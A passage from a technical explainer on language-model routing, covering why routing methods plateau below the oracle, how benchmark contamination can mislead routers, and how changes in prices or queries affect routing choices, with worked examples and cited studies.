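A router has more chances to lower accuracy when one model dominates the others. Even with all the weight on accuracy, Avengers-Pro scored 0.2 to 2.2 points below GPT-5 on each of the seven datasets where GPT-5 was the best model. It scored higher overall because of large gains on the other three.

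The router also has to recognise the subject from the query, and a label as broad as "coding" isn't enough. Short coding exercises and the contest problems in LiveCodeBench suit different small models, and Avengers did well on both, so it could evidently distinguish the two kinds of problem.

Large price differences between models make routing useful even when it can't improve accuracy. In the pool of leading models, one setting of Avengers-Pro scored 60.4% for $14.44, which is 92% of GPT-5's accuracy for 11% of its cost. No single model offered a similar bargain, since only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 58%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cost more than GPT-5. Routing would have been unnecessary if a cheap model had come close to GPT-5 on every dataset.

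A single strong model is safer when accuracy matters much more than price and that model leads on most of the buyer's tasks. This may be true of long coding tasks, since GPT-5.4 alone did better than ACRouter on the agentic tasks in CodeRouterBench after a rerun by Zhou and colleagues.

A single new model can also overtake a pool of older ones. The nearest-neighbour router on RouterArena chooses among models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. It scored 58.7%, which RouterArena reports as 79% of what a perfect router for that pool would score. A perfect router would therefore have scored only about 74%, the same as GPT-5 alone. None of these comparisons includes newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, that have since overtaken GPT-5.

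## Why do different routing methods reach nearly the same accuracy?

Most routing methods learn much the same information from their profiling sets, namely how strong each model is overall and on broad kinds of query. They rarely learn which model will solve a particular hard query, and most of the oracle's lead comes from such queries. The main evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who tested 21 methods.

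### The plateau

Lu and colleagues took 18 published methods and three standard baselines and ran them with up to six embedding models each. They used four public outcome matrices and built a fifth, Nine-by-30k, from 31,027 queries in 57 datasets, answered by nine models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. These are the results when only accuracy counts, averaged over the embedding models:

| Benchmark | Models in pool | Best method | Nearest neighbours | Spread of top five | Oracle gap of best method |
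|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.39% | 80.39% | 0.04 points | 11.3 points |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.38% | 68.36% | 0.07 points | 14.3 points |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.51% | 67.16% | 0.52 points | 30.5 points |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.12% | 82.08% | 0.23 points | 12.7 points |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.85% | 86.78% | 0.21 points | 11.1 points |

Lu and colleagues found that the top five methods were 0.22 points apart on average, and none of the differences they could test was statistically significant. They call this shared level of accuracy the routing plateau. Some methods fell well below it, such as Hybrid LLM, which averaged 66.1% over the five benchmarks, compared with 77.0% for the leader. Nearest-neighbour search was among the top three on every benchmark. Even the best combination of method and embedding model fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of the oracle.

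On RouterBench, the plateau is barely higher than the best single model. Two methods scored exactly 80.27% with several different embedding models, probably because they sent every query to GPT-4. The best method scored only 0.12 points more. The same reasoning gives a gain of about 1 point on Nine-by-30k. Routing helped much more on EmbedLLM, where the best router beat the best single model by 6.7 points. The oracle scored 30.5 points more than that router and 37.2 points more than that model.

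Methods with nearly equal accuracy can still differ in cost. On RouterBench, CARROT and a clustering router were within 0.05 points of each other in accuracy. When accuracy and cost were weighted equally, the clustering router had a utility of 33.3 out of 100 and CARROT had 29.7. The leading methods were also close on this measure, but the choice of method matters more to a buyer who wants to save money.

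The results also provide little evidence about coding, because only 16 of the 5,000 test queries in Nine-by-30k are coding problems. On the 128 maths queries, the top five routers were within 0.9 points of each other, and the best was 6.5 points below the oracle.

### What the routers learn

In the ten-query example, a router that picks models by their average accuracy in each subject gets 9 right. To get the tenth, it would have to predict that only Small, the weakest model overall, can solve query 10. Lu and colleagues propose that real routers fail on queries like this one.

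A query counts as hard if at most three models in the pool solve it (at most 33 for the pool of 112). On RouterBench, 13.2% of the queries were hard. Routers trailed the oracle by an average of 51.5 points on these and 4.6 points on the rest. The hard queries therefore added 0.132 × 51.5 = 6.8 points to the overall gap, and the others added 0.868 × 4.6 = 4.0 points. Across the five benchmarks, hard queries accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap.

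This pattern is weak evidence for the explanation, because any router will fail more often when few models are right. A random choice among nine models is wrong 67% of the time if three can solve the query, and 22% of the time if seven can. The routers' choices are better evidence. Routers used each model about as often on hard queries as on all queries, and strongly favoured the model with the highest overall score. But the correct answers to hard queries were spread much more evenly across the pool.

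Routers with the same accuracy can make different choices. On CARROT/SPROUT, some pairs of routers chose different models for 70% of the queries. Their scores stayed close because the queries that only one router got right were split roughly evenly between the two. On Nine-by-30k, when two routers disagreed, exactly one was right in about 14.5% of cases, and one router's share of wins exceeded the other's by only about 1.1 points.

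Suppose two such routers choose different models for 500 of 1,000 queries. On about 428 of the 500, both chosen models are right or both are wrong, so the choice doesn't affect accuracy. On the other 72, the first router's choice might be right 39 times and the second's 33 times. The routers' overall accuracy would then differ by only 0.6 points.

### Why nearest neighbours keep up

In 2025, Li argued that routers had become more complicated than necessary. Li measured the area under each router's curve of accuracy against cost, out of a maximum of 100, and averaged it over ten pools of models. Nearest-neighbour search with k = 100 scored 52.7, a graph-based router 51.8 and a neural network 51.7. Random choice scored 40.4 and the oracle 64.9. A simple linear router scored highest among the routers, at 53.1, so the results support simple methods generally more than nearest-neighbour search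 specifically.

Simple methods were also faster. Nearest-neighbour search took 66 seconds to route all the queries in RouterBench. The graph-based routers and those using attention, a more elaborate kind of neural network, took more than 860 seconds, even though they ran on graphics processors and nearest-neighbour search did not.

Li attributes the results to locality. If two queries have embeddings less than a distance δ apart, each model should have nearly the same utility on both. To test this, Li compared how the models ranked on pairs of queries. Agreement between the rankings fell as the distance between the queries grew, with a correlation of −0.82 on ARC-Challenge and −0.88 on GSM8K. These correlations seem to come from averages over groups of query pairs, so they probably overstate how well distance predicts agreement for any one pair.

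Li also proves that the number of stored queries the method needs grows roughly as (1/δ)^d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the embeddings really vary. With δ = 0.1, the method needs about 100 queries if d is 2, but 10 billion if d is 10. Li estimates that d is between 2 and 28 for RouterBench, so the proof supports using nearest neighbours only near the bottom of that range.

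Lu and colleagues tested more directly whether trained routers learn anything that nearest-neighbour search misses. For each query, they paired every model that solved it with every model that didn't, and checked how often the router gave the successful model the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On Nine-by-30k, nearest-neighbour search was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 63.7% to 66.7% for 11 other routers. No router beat nearest-neighbour search by more than 0.6 percentage points on any benchmark.

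Similar queries may share a best model simply because they are the same type of task. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, tested 14 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 294 questions of seven types in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran each question twice and counted a model as correct only if it was right both times. The best single model missed 29 questions that another model solved. Choosing one model for each task type recovered 21 of them. Seven of the remaining eight were coding problems, so "coding" seems too broad a category for choosing a model.

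But Lee chose the models using the same questions it scored them on. With 14 models to choose from and only 42 questions of each type, some of the 21 recovered questions probably reflect luck. Task type also can't explain most of the gap on Nine-by-30k. Within its reading and question-answering tasks, the best router was 15.6 points below the oracle.

### Does more training help?

Perhaps routers had too few examples to learn finer differences. To test this, Lu and colleagues increased the training set for Nine-by-30k from 23,027 queries to 302,371, about thirteen times as many, and kept the test queries the same. They also tried an embedding model with 340 million parameters instead of 110 million, and fine-tuning, which adjusts the embedding model itself during training. The average accuracy of eight routers started at 68.14% and improved as follows:

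| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Larger embedding model | 0.13 points |
| Fine-tuning | 0.42 points |
| More data | 0.47 points |
| More data and fine-tuning | 1.19 points |
| All three | 1.24 points |

With all three changes, the routers still averaged 13.3 points below the oracle, and seven of the eight were within 0.85 points of each other. Nearest-neighbour search matched their average of 69.38% using the larger dataset and embedding model but no fine-tuning.

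A shortage of data therefore explains little of the gap, at least for these routers. More data and fine-tuning together helped more than the sum of their separate gains, so even larger datasets might help further. But if thirteen times as much data adds about a point, closing the gap this way would take vastly more data.

The embedding models may be a more important limit. The largest in any of these tests had about 500 million parameters. When Varshney's team at NVIDIA used activations from a model with 122 billion parameters, their router beat nearest neighbours on all three pools. This suggests that a query can contain useful information that small embedding models miss.

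### How much of the oracle's lead is luck?

The oracle chooses a model after seeing the answers, so its accuracy includes lucky answers that no router could predict. To measure this effect, Lu and colleagues collected ten answers from each of the nine models for every test query in Nine-by-30k, and counted a model as correct on a query if the majority of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%. Its lead over the best router's original 68.4% fell from 14.3 points to 13.3, so about 93% of the gap remained.

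This test has two weaknesses. Lu and colleagues didn't rescore the router, so they compared an oracle judged on majority votes with a router judged on single answers. Majority votes also remove less luck than they seem to. As an extreme case, suppose nine models each have an independent 50% chance of solving a query. No router can do better than 50%, but an oracle that sees one answer from each model would score 99.8%. If each model instead gave ten answers and needed at least six to be right, the oracle would still score 98.6%, and nearly half of that score would be luck.

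A stricter test picks the best model for each query using one set of answers, then scores that choice on another set. *VidRouteBench* (2026) did this for models that generate video. The per-query choices beat the best single model by 0.426 in the benchmark's units on the run used to choose them, but by only 0.199 on a second run, so just 47% of the apparent advantage was reproducible. Video scores may be noisier than checks of code or maths, so the figure doesn't apply directly to those, but the same test would work on Nine-by-30k.

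The amount of luck depends on the queries. In Chen's tests, the oracle's lead over the one-model ceiling was much larger on GPQA than on GSM8K because GPQA has more questions that no model answers reliably. The lead came from 73 of the 198 GPQA questions but only 13 of the 500 GSM8K questions, and it averaged about 14 points on those questions in both sets.

How much a router can gain also depends on how different the models are. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) compared five versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used in training. The oracle gap appeared to be 0.113, but chance variation alone could produce 0.096 of it. In a control case built with predictable differences between the models, a router recovered about half the oracle gap.

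Fowler and colleagues likewise found that oracle scores are systematically too high unless corrected for luck. But the models in a more varied pool seem to have different strengths. On 29 of the 294 questions in Lee's test (about 10%), another model was right in both runs when the best single model was not. Two runs can't rule out luck completely, and the result doesn't show that a router could recognise these strengths from the query.

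Chance also makes those strengths harder to learn. Lee set the models to answer as consistently as possible, but 5.4% of the scores still changed between the two runs. A router learns most from queries on which the models' results differ. In a study of AI agents that use websites, *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) found that the results of these queries were the ones that changed when the researchers repeated a run.

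### Routers that overuse the strongest model

Relying on overall strength can waste money without reducing accuracy. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) tested routers that choose the highest-scoring model within a budget. As the budget rose on RouterBench, several routers sent nearly every query to GPT-4, while the oracle used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries. An earlier version of the paper called this routing collapse.

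To find the cause, Lai and colleagues split each model's score into its average over all queries and an adjustment for the particular query. Suppose Large averages 0.8 and Small averages 0.6, and an easy query adds 0.1 to both. Large still scores higher, 0.9 to 0.7, although both would answer correctly. Once the budget allows Large, its price no longer affects the choice, so the router picks Large.

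The experiments fit this account. When an expensive model and a cheaper one did equally well, a nearest-neighbour router scored the expensive one higher 78.8% of the time. Using only the average scores raised this to 94.8%. Using only the adjustments lowered it to 46–49%, close to an even split, for this router and two of the three other types tested. The fourth type, a classifier, had a much weaker preference for expensive models.

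The paper's remedy, EquiRouter, learns to rank the models for each query. It should rank them by answer quality and break ties in favor of the cheaper model. In the ten-query example, all three models solve query 1, so the order is Small, Middle, Large. Only Small fails query 3, so the order for that query is Middle, Large, Small.

EquiRouter matched the strongest model's accuracy on RouterBench at 89.1% of that model's cost, compared with 97.5% for the best competing router. On three other benchmarks, it needed between 78% and 95% of the strongest model's cost. EquiRouter's highest accuracy on RouterBench was 80.55%, almost the same as the best competitor's 80.56%. Lu and colleagues also found that its average accuracy, 76.8%, was close to that of other routers.

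The preference for cheaper models explains only a small part of the saving. Without it, EquiRouter's cost rose from 89.1% to 89.3% of the strongest model's on RouterBench, and by at most 1.5 points on the other benchmarks. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning to rank the models and from how EquiRouter combines information about the query and each model.

Routers can also collapse onto a weak model. Garg and Sagtani's did when trained on labels naming the cheapest correct model. Their router scored 54.1% on MMLU, where they estimated a ceiling of about 82% from the stored answers. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes collapse to noise in the labels for individual queries and replaces those labels with ones based on groups of similar queries. That should reduce the effect of lucky answers, but it could also hide the differences between individual queries that a router needs to get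 past the plateau.

### Would a partial attempt help?

Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need to use part of an attempted answer, or a model's confidence after a first try. An attempt can reveal difficulties that are not apparent from the query, such as a bug that affects several files. They did not test this idea, and results elsewhere are mixed. SWE-Router, which reads a cheap model's first few steps, did better than routers that read only the bug report on one set of tasks, but not on another.

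An attempt also provides more information about the model that made it than about the alternatives. If a cheap model does poorly, the query may be hard for every model, which is why Bouchard found little benefit from adding a third model to a cascade. A partial attempt may therefore be more useful for deciding whether to stop using a cheap model than for choosing among ten others. In coding, it may be even better to let the cheap model finish its program and then test it.

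The query alone may still support better routing. Shihab and colleagues point out that the failure of particular routers shows only the limits of those routers and the information they used. A large model needs much less compute to read a query than to answer it, so a better reading is worth trying before generating partial attempts.

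## Can a router inherit benchmark contamination?

A router can inherit benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark questions or answers. Contamination can raise the model's score above its real ability, and a router that relies on that score will send the model queries it can't answer. Routers are especially exposed because they select models that score unusually well on one kind of query, and scores alone don't distinguish a model that has memorised the questions from a real specialist.

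### Three separate problems

Three different problems often go under the name of contamination, and they need different remedies:

- **A model saw the profiling questions in training.** The router's estimate of that model's quality is then too high.
- **The router's own training and test queries overlap.** The router then scores better in the test than it would on new queries, even if every model's results are accurate.
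- **Someone chose the pool or the tiers using inflated scores.** A useful model may then be missing before the router makes any choice.

Overlap between the router's training and test queries is the easiest kind of contamination to fix, because the researchers have both sets and can compare them. It also tends to do less harm than memorisation by a model, because a router trained on a test query learns which model did well on it, but not the answer. It is much harder to find out whether a model was trained on the test questions, since companies rarely publish their training data.

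### A contaminated model in the ten-query example

In the ten-query example, Middle solves four of the five maths queries. Suppose that it solved queries 8 and 9 only because they were in its training data, and that all the other results are uncontaminated.

| | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, recorded | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Maths, on new queries | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Overall, recorded | 60% | 70% | 80% |
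| Overall, on new queries | 60% | 50% | 80% |

The rule that sends coding queries to Large and maths queries to Middle appears to get 9 of 10 right, compared with 8 for Large alone. On ten new queries with the same underlying success rates, the rule would get about 7 right (5 in coding and 2 in maths), while Large alone would still get about 8.

With clean scores, Small and Large tie in maths, so a sensible rule would send maths to Small because it is cheaper. That rule gets about 8 right for 55 cents, whereas the contaminated rule gets 7 right for 70 cents.

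Contamination also makes routing look more promising than it is. Only Middle solved query 9, and it did so from memory, so with clean results an oracle would get 9 of 10 queries right instead of all 10. The gap between Large and the oracle would then be 10 percentage points instead of 20.

An ordinary test on held-out queries wouldn't reveal the problem. If Middle had seen the whole benchmark, it would do just as well on the held-out questions as on those used for profiling. Adding more questions from the same benchmark would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

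The choice of pool can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a buyer starts with Large and has room for one more model. In the recorded results, Middle and Small each solve one of the two queries that Large fails, and the buyer might pick Middle for its higher average. In reality, only Small adds anything. Once the buyer has left Small out, the router can't choose it, even if the router's data are good later.

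### When contamination leaves the choice unchanged

An inflated score does not affect the router's choice if the model would have ranked first anyway. Large solves all five coding queries, while Small and Middle solve three each. If Large had memorised one of the five and could solve only 80% of coding queries, it would still be the right choice, though the buyer would overestimate the router's performance.

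The models' ranking also stays the same if every score is 10 points too high. The utility rule, which weighs estimated quality against cost, still selects the same model because every model's utility rises by the same amount.

But a rule with a fixed pass mark can fail. Suppose the router picks the cheapest model that scores at least 70% overall. With the original averages of 60%, 70% and 80%, it picks Middle. If all three scores are inflated by 10 points, they become 70%, 80% and 90%, and the router picks Small, whose true score is 60%.

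Equal exposure to the questions doesn't produce equal inflation, because a weak model has more to gain from memorised answers. If a model has memorised a share s of the questions and would solve a share p of the rest, then

recorded score = s + (1 − s) × p.

Suppose all three models have memorised half of the benchmark's coding questions. Large really solves 100% of coding queries, so its score can't rise. Small and Middle really solve 60% but now appear to solve 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%, which cuts Large's lead from 40 points to 20. With a weight of 0.2 on cost, Small's utility rises from 0.46 to 0.62 while Large's stays at 0.60, so the router switches to Small and loses 40 points of real accuracy on coding queries. Contamination that affects every model equally can therefore push a cost-conscious router towards cheap models.

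A small difference in exposure between models can change their ranking. A model that can solve 55% of queries without memorisation overtakes a clean one that solves 60% once it has memorised just over 11% of the questions.

A cascade is better protected because it checks each answer before accepting it. If profiling overstates Small's accuracy, a good checker rejects more of Small's answers than expected and passes those queries to Large. With a perfect checker, if Small's success rate fell from 60% to 40%, the average cost would rise from 5 cents to 7 cents a query, but Small's wrong answers would not reach the user.

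### Does contamination inflate some models more than others?

Some evidence suggests that models differ in how far their benchmark scores can be trusted. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, tested 12 models on 100 questions from a public multiple-choice benchmark. In the baseline, one copy of a model passed each question on as fully as it could to a second copy, which answered without seeing the original. In the other settings, one to nine copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant text, and the answering copy received all these damaged versions together.

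A model that has never seen a question shouldn't do better with damaged versions of it than with the complete one. But Qwen3-Next-80B scored above its baseline in all nine settings and Seed-2.0-Lite in eight, while DeepSeek-Chat did so in only one. Qwen3.5-35B had the largest single gain, 26 points. Song, Yan and colleagues suggest that fragments of a familiar question, once combined, can trigger the model's memory of the answer.

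The test is indirect, and other explanations are possible. Nine rewordings may contain more usable information than one copy's attempt to pass on the question. The study also compared all nine settings with the same baseline run, so a chance error in that run could make an uncontaminated model look suspicious in all nine. The results give reason to doubt that scores are inflated equally across models, but they don't show how many points to subtract from any model's score.

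Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, had more control because they contaminated the models themselves. They started with 14 open models and kept 10 that passed three tests for earlier contamination. One test checks whether a model assigns relatively high probability to even the least predictable words of a question. Another checks whether it assigns higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled one. Both tests need these probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal.

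The team then trained each model on questions from five benchmarks, one benchmark at a time. In the mild version, they mixed the questions with 20,000 other training examples and trained for one pass. In the intensive version, they trained on the benchmark alone for three passes. Accuracy rose in the vast majority of cases.

Mild contamination changed the result, from wrong to right or the reverse, on 8% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, 12% in MMLU, 25% in GSM8K and 29% in RepliQA, which asks about invented people and places. Intensive contamination changed 40% on RepliQA. A model that has seen several benchmarks may therefore gain far more in one subject than in another, which is a serious problem for a router that compares models subject by subject. However, the models tested had only 3 to 34 billion parameters, and none of the benchmarks tested coding.

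### What routing studies checked

Ong and colleagues checked RouteLLM's training data for overlap with its test questions. They compared each test question's embedding with those of the training queries and dropped the question if its similarity to any query reached 0.95, where 1 means that two embeddings point in exactly the same direction.

This removes copies and close paraphrases but keeps questions that are only similar, which is reasonable because a router learns most from similar queries. When Ong and colleagues added MMLU questions to the training data, the average similarity between an MMLU test question and its nearest training query rose from 0.48 to 0.57, still far below the cut-off.

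The filter can't show whether GPT-4 or Mixtral, the two models the router chose between, were themselves trained on MMLU or GSM8K. If they were, the added MMLU questions would have trained the router on inflated results, and learning those results would have raised its score on the MMLU test.

RouteLLM's tiers are less open to this problem because they come from votes on Chatbot Arena, where people type in their own queries. A model can't have memorised a query someone has just made up. But the votes measure which answers people prefer, and they put Claude 1 in a higher tier than its successors, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

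PerfOrch, the coding orchestrator, raises two of the three problems. Chen and colleagues ranked the models on all of HumanEval-X and then used the same problems as one of their tests, so the overlap there is complete. They also applied the same rankings to EffiBench-X, BigCodeBench and APPS, which they hadn't used for profiling. This avoids the overlap, but the models may still have seen the questions in training. APPS came out in 2021, years before any of the models in the pool, and its problems come from public websites for programming contests and interview practice.

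The single-model scores show that a ranking from one public benchmark can fail badly on another. GPT-4o scored highest of the five models on the Python problems in HumanEval-X, at 95.1%, but lowest on those in EffiBench-X, at 41.7%. Qwen 2.5 72B came fourth on the HumanEval-X problems, at 92.7%, and first on the EffiBench-X problems, at 86.0%. A router that chose one model for all Python queries by its HumanEval-X score would have picked the worst of the five for EffiBench-X.

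Contamination is only one possible reason for this reversal. GPT-4o may have been trained on the HumanEval-X problems, Qwen may have been trained on the contest problems in EffiBench-X, or Qwen may be better at hard algorithms. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

For PerfOrch itself, a wrong ranking mainly means more retries and higher token use, as Chen and colleagues note. They discuss noisy measurements and wrong category labels as possible weaknesses, but not whether the problems were in the models' training data.

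Zhou and colleagues used a similarity filter to remove agentic tasks from CodeRouterBench, their benchmark for ACRouter, if the prompts closely resembled those in the profiling set. This was sensible because the profiling set includes bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the agentic set draws on SWE-bench Verified, and both are subsets of SWE-bench.

The 2,919 ordinary test tasks did not go through this filter. A fixed formula assigned each task to profiling or testing, in effect at random. But the same sources appear under several task types. LiveCodeBench supplies problems for both algorithm design and test generation, and versions of HumanEval appear under code generation, code completion and test generation. One problem could therefore be in the profiling set as a request for a program and in the test set as a request for tests. Such overlap would help routers that look up similar past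 tasks.

Zhou and colleagues do not report checking whether the eight models had been trained on the tasks. In profiling, GLM-5 scored 47.2% on algorithm design, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best model overall, scored 25.4%. GLM-5 may be much better at algorithms, or it may have been trained on more of the problems. A router that relies on the profile would send algorithm-design queries to GLM-5 in either case.

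None of these three studies compared a router built from contaminated scores with one built from clean scores, so they can't show how much contamination reduces a router's accuracy in practice. Researchers could measure this by adapting the method used by Sun and colleagues. They could train one model in a pool on the profiling questions, build one router using its scores from before that training and another using its scores from after, and test both routers on new queries.

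### Why a new benchmark may contain old questions

A router is trained on a profiling set of perhaps a few thousand queries, while each model it chooses from has been trained on a large part of the public web, which may include the benchmark, discussions of its questions and worked solutions. Every model in the pool may therefore have been trained on a benchmark that is absent from the router's profiling set.

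A benchmark's release date isn't a reliable guide to contamination either. CodeRouterBench came out in 2026, but many of its ordinary tasks come from collections such as HumanEval and MBPP, which date from 2021.

SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness. Its tasks, released in 2024, pair issues from public code repositories on GitHub with the changes that fixed them, so both the questions and correct answers were online before most current models were trained. Routing researchers still used it in 2026, for profiling as well as testing. SWE-Router's training data included 400 of its 500 tasks. Some of CodeRouterBench's agentic tasks also come from it, and others come from three benchmarks published in 2026, LongCLI-Bench, FeatureBench and SWE-CI. A high score on SWE-bench Verified may still reflect real skill, but it is weak evidence that a model will repair an unpublished bug.

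### Rewriting the questions

The cheapest remedy is to reword the questions so that a memorised answer no longer helps. Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of doing this and measured two things. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewriting. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which a model's result stays the same after the team trains it on the originals. A good method would score high on both. These are some of the results on MMLU after mild contamination:

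| Change to the question | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88.2% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 93.5% | 88.8% |
| Translate into Chinese | 76.1% | 88.0% |
| Reword the question, add context and wrong options, reorder the options | 68.6% | 90.1% |
| Write a new question in the same style | 69.6% | 91.2% |
| Write a new question that tests recall of related facts | 65.5% | 97.1% |

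Small changes left the questions almost as easy to answer from memory as before. Heavier rewording helped a little but changed the result on nearly a third of the questions for models that had seen neither version. No method significantly improved on the unchanged questions across all five benchmarks. Translation into Chinese did not increase resistance to contamination on MMLU, but it raised it from 71% to 97% on RepliQA.

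Some rewrites also introduced errors. One changed the question "At what age can you vote?" to ask about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

Low fidelity, meaning that the new questions give different results from the old ones, matters less for routing than for preserving a benchmark. Routing only requires that the new questions rank the models correctly for the queries users will send. The methods that write new questions may therefore be more useful for routing than their fidelity suggests, but a language model supplies the answers to those questions, so someone has to check them.

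Evidence on rewritten coding problems is thinner. Chen and colleagues cite ObfusEval, a benchmark that disguises functions from real projects, on which pass rates fell by up to 62.5%. This drop doesn't measure memorisation alone, because disguised code is also harder to understand. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test a model that had never seen the original functions.

### Newer questions and private tests

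Questions written after a model's training ended give stronger protection against contamination. LiveCodeBench keeps adding recent contest problems for this reason, and another benchmark dates its LeetCode problems so that researchers can test each model only on those published after its training.

For a router, the test questions have to be newer than the training data of every model in the pool. Suppose one model's training data ends in January and another's in July. A problem published in April is new to the first model but may be familiar to the second, so including it would favour the second. Only questions from August onwards are usable, and there may be few of them. With 40 problems and a true success rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank models of similar quality. Adding a model with more recent training data moves the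 date forward again.

Writing new questions is expensive in fields that need experts. According to Sun and colleagues, GPQA's 448 questions cost more than $120,000, or about $270 each.

A company can often build a private test more cheaply from its own work. Its bug records and past changes to its programs provide tasks, and its existing tests show whether a new solution works. These tasks also resemble the queries the router will receive, which public benchmarks may not. The private tasks aren't completely safe from contamination, since private code often borrows from public code. The company also has to send the tasks to each model's provider, which might keep them, but the tests that grade the answers can stay on the company's own computers.

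A private test is also a useful check on public scores. Suppose Middle scores 80% on public maths questions and 40% on private ones, while Small and Large score 60% on both. Middle may have memorised the public questions, or it may be bad at the company's kind of maths. The company doesn't need to know which, because either would be a reason to use the private scores.

### Learning from live results

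A router can also correct inflated scores while in use by checking answers to real queries and updating its estimates, as ACRouter does. Memorised benchmark answers are little help on a user's own problem, so a contaminated model's estimate should fall as the router checks more answers.

How fast it falls depends on how much weight the router gives to the old scores. Suppose Middle solved 80 of 100 maths questions in profiling but really solves 40% of new ones, and the router correctly puts Small at 60%. If the router counts old and new results equally, then after n live queries Middle's estimated quality will be about

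(80 + 0.4n) / (100 + n).

This drops to 60% when n reaches 100. By then, Middle has solved about 40 live queries, while Small would have solved 60 at a quarter of the price. With 1,000 profiling questions, the correction would take about 1,000 live queries. A router can recover sooner by giving recent results more weight.

CodeRouterBench provides some evidence that live results can correct a misleading profile, although the profile there was misleading because the type of task had changed. Zhou and colleagues tested two simple routers that started from the same profiling set as the others but updated their estimates after each task. These routers solved 46% and 50% of the agentic tasks, far more than most of the routers that couldn't update. But they learned from the benchmark's true scores, which a router in real use wouldn't have.

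Live feedback also covers only the models the router chooses, so the router may never correct its low estimate of a clean model that looked weak beside contaminated ones. The router can avoid this by occasionally sending a query to a model that isn't its first choice, at the risk of a worse answer. Live feedback works best for coding queries that come with tests. Without a reliable check, the router's new estimates may be inflated too.

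## What happens when the questions, models or prices change?

A router's estimates come from past queries, sent to particular models at particular prices, and all of these can change within weeks. According to the blog post *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, and Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, between June 26 and July 24, 2026. A router profiled in early June would have had no scores for any of them.

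### When prices change

On July 30, five weeks after announcing Luna, OpenAI cut the model's price by 80%, from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. It made a smaller cut to Sol's price in August, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026). Prices also go up. In *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026), the website overfeed.news counted 252 price changes that month among the 374 paid models on OpenRouter, and 123 of them were increases. Most models kept the same price all month, but the median change was 24%.

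A change of that size can reverse a router's choice. In the ten-query example, with a weight of 0.2 on cost and each model's overall average as its quality, the utility rule gives Middle 0.48 and Large 0.44. Suppose Large's price falls from 10 cents to 7, while 10 cents still counts as a cost of 1. Large's utility becomes 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.50, so the router switches to Large, although no model's quality has changed. Any price cut of more than 20% would cause the same switch.

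The result depends on keeping the cost scale fixed. If the router rescales costs so that the most expensive model always costs 1, Large's utility stays at 0.44 after the price cut. The rescaled costs of the other two models rise, Middle's more than Small's. A price cut for Large, the best model, therefore makes the router switch from Middle to Small, the worst model.

Price changes are the easiest of the three to handle. If the operator has stored the number of tokens in each answer, they can calculate the new costs by multiplying those counts by the new prices, without running the models again.

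### When users ask new kinds of question

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied queries that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They used a score called MAUVE to measure how much two sets of queries overlap, with lower scores meaning a bigger difference. Queries from different periods averaged 0.54, while queries from different places, such as California and Tokyo, averaged 0.05. A router profiled on users in one region may therefore work much less well for users elsewhere than for users in the same region a few months later.

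Seegmiller and Preum tested the effect on small language models trained on these queries, not on routers. In one case, they compared a model trained on early queries with a copy trained on more recent data. On later queries, the model trained on early queries lost 53% of the comparisons and tied 15%.

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* provides more direct evidence by testing routers on types of question they had never seen. The researchers removed one dataset at a time from Hu and colleagues' outcome matrix, built the routers on the rest, and tested them on the missing one. Nearest-neighbour search had an average utility of 0.6615, compared with 0.6618 for the best single model. On a second outcome matrix, the figures were 0.7529 and 0.7575, so routing brought no benefit on either.

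The cause seems to be misleading neighbours. Normally, about 95% of a query's 100 nearest neighbours come from its own dataset. When that dataset is removed, one other dataset supplies 78% of them on average in the first matrix, and it is rarely the one that best predicts which models will do well. Using a language model's activations instead of embeddings raised the utility of nearest-neighbour search to 0.7007 and 0.7731, so better information about the query prevents some of the loss in utility.

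Smaller changes do less harm. For *LLM Router*, Varshney's team trained six routers on science and engineering questions from one benchmark, then tested them on its humanities and social science questions. Accuracy was 0.4 to 5.7 points lower than when they trained on a full mixture of questions, though that mixture was also larger, so some of the loss may come from having less data. GraphRouter lost the most and fell from first place to fourth, so a ranking on familiar questions may not hold on new ones. A change in the form of the task can do far more harm, as it did for the static routers that did worse than random choice on CodeRouterBench's agentic tasks.

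### Topic and difficulty

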